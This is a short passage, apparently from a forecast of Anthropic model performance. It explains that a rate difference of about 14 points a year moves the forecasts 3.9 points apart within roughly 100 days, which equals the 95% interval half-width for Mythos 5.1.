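In a forecast of Anthropic's own models, the slope soon matters more than the starting point. The old and new rates differ by about 14 points a year, so after roughly 100 days the forecasts based on them are 3.9 points apart, the half-width of the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1.
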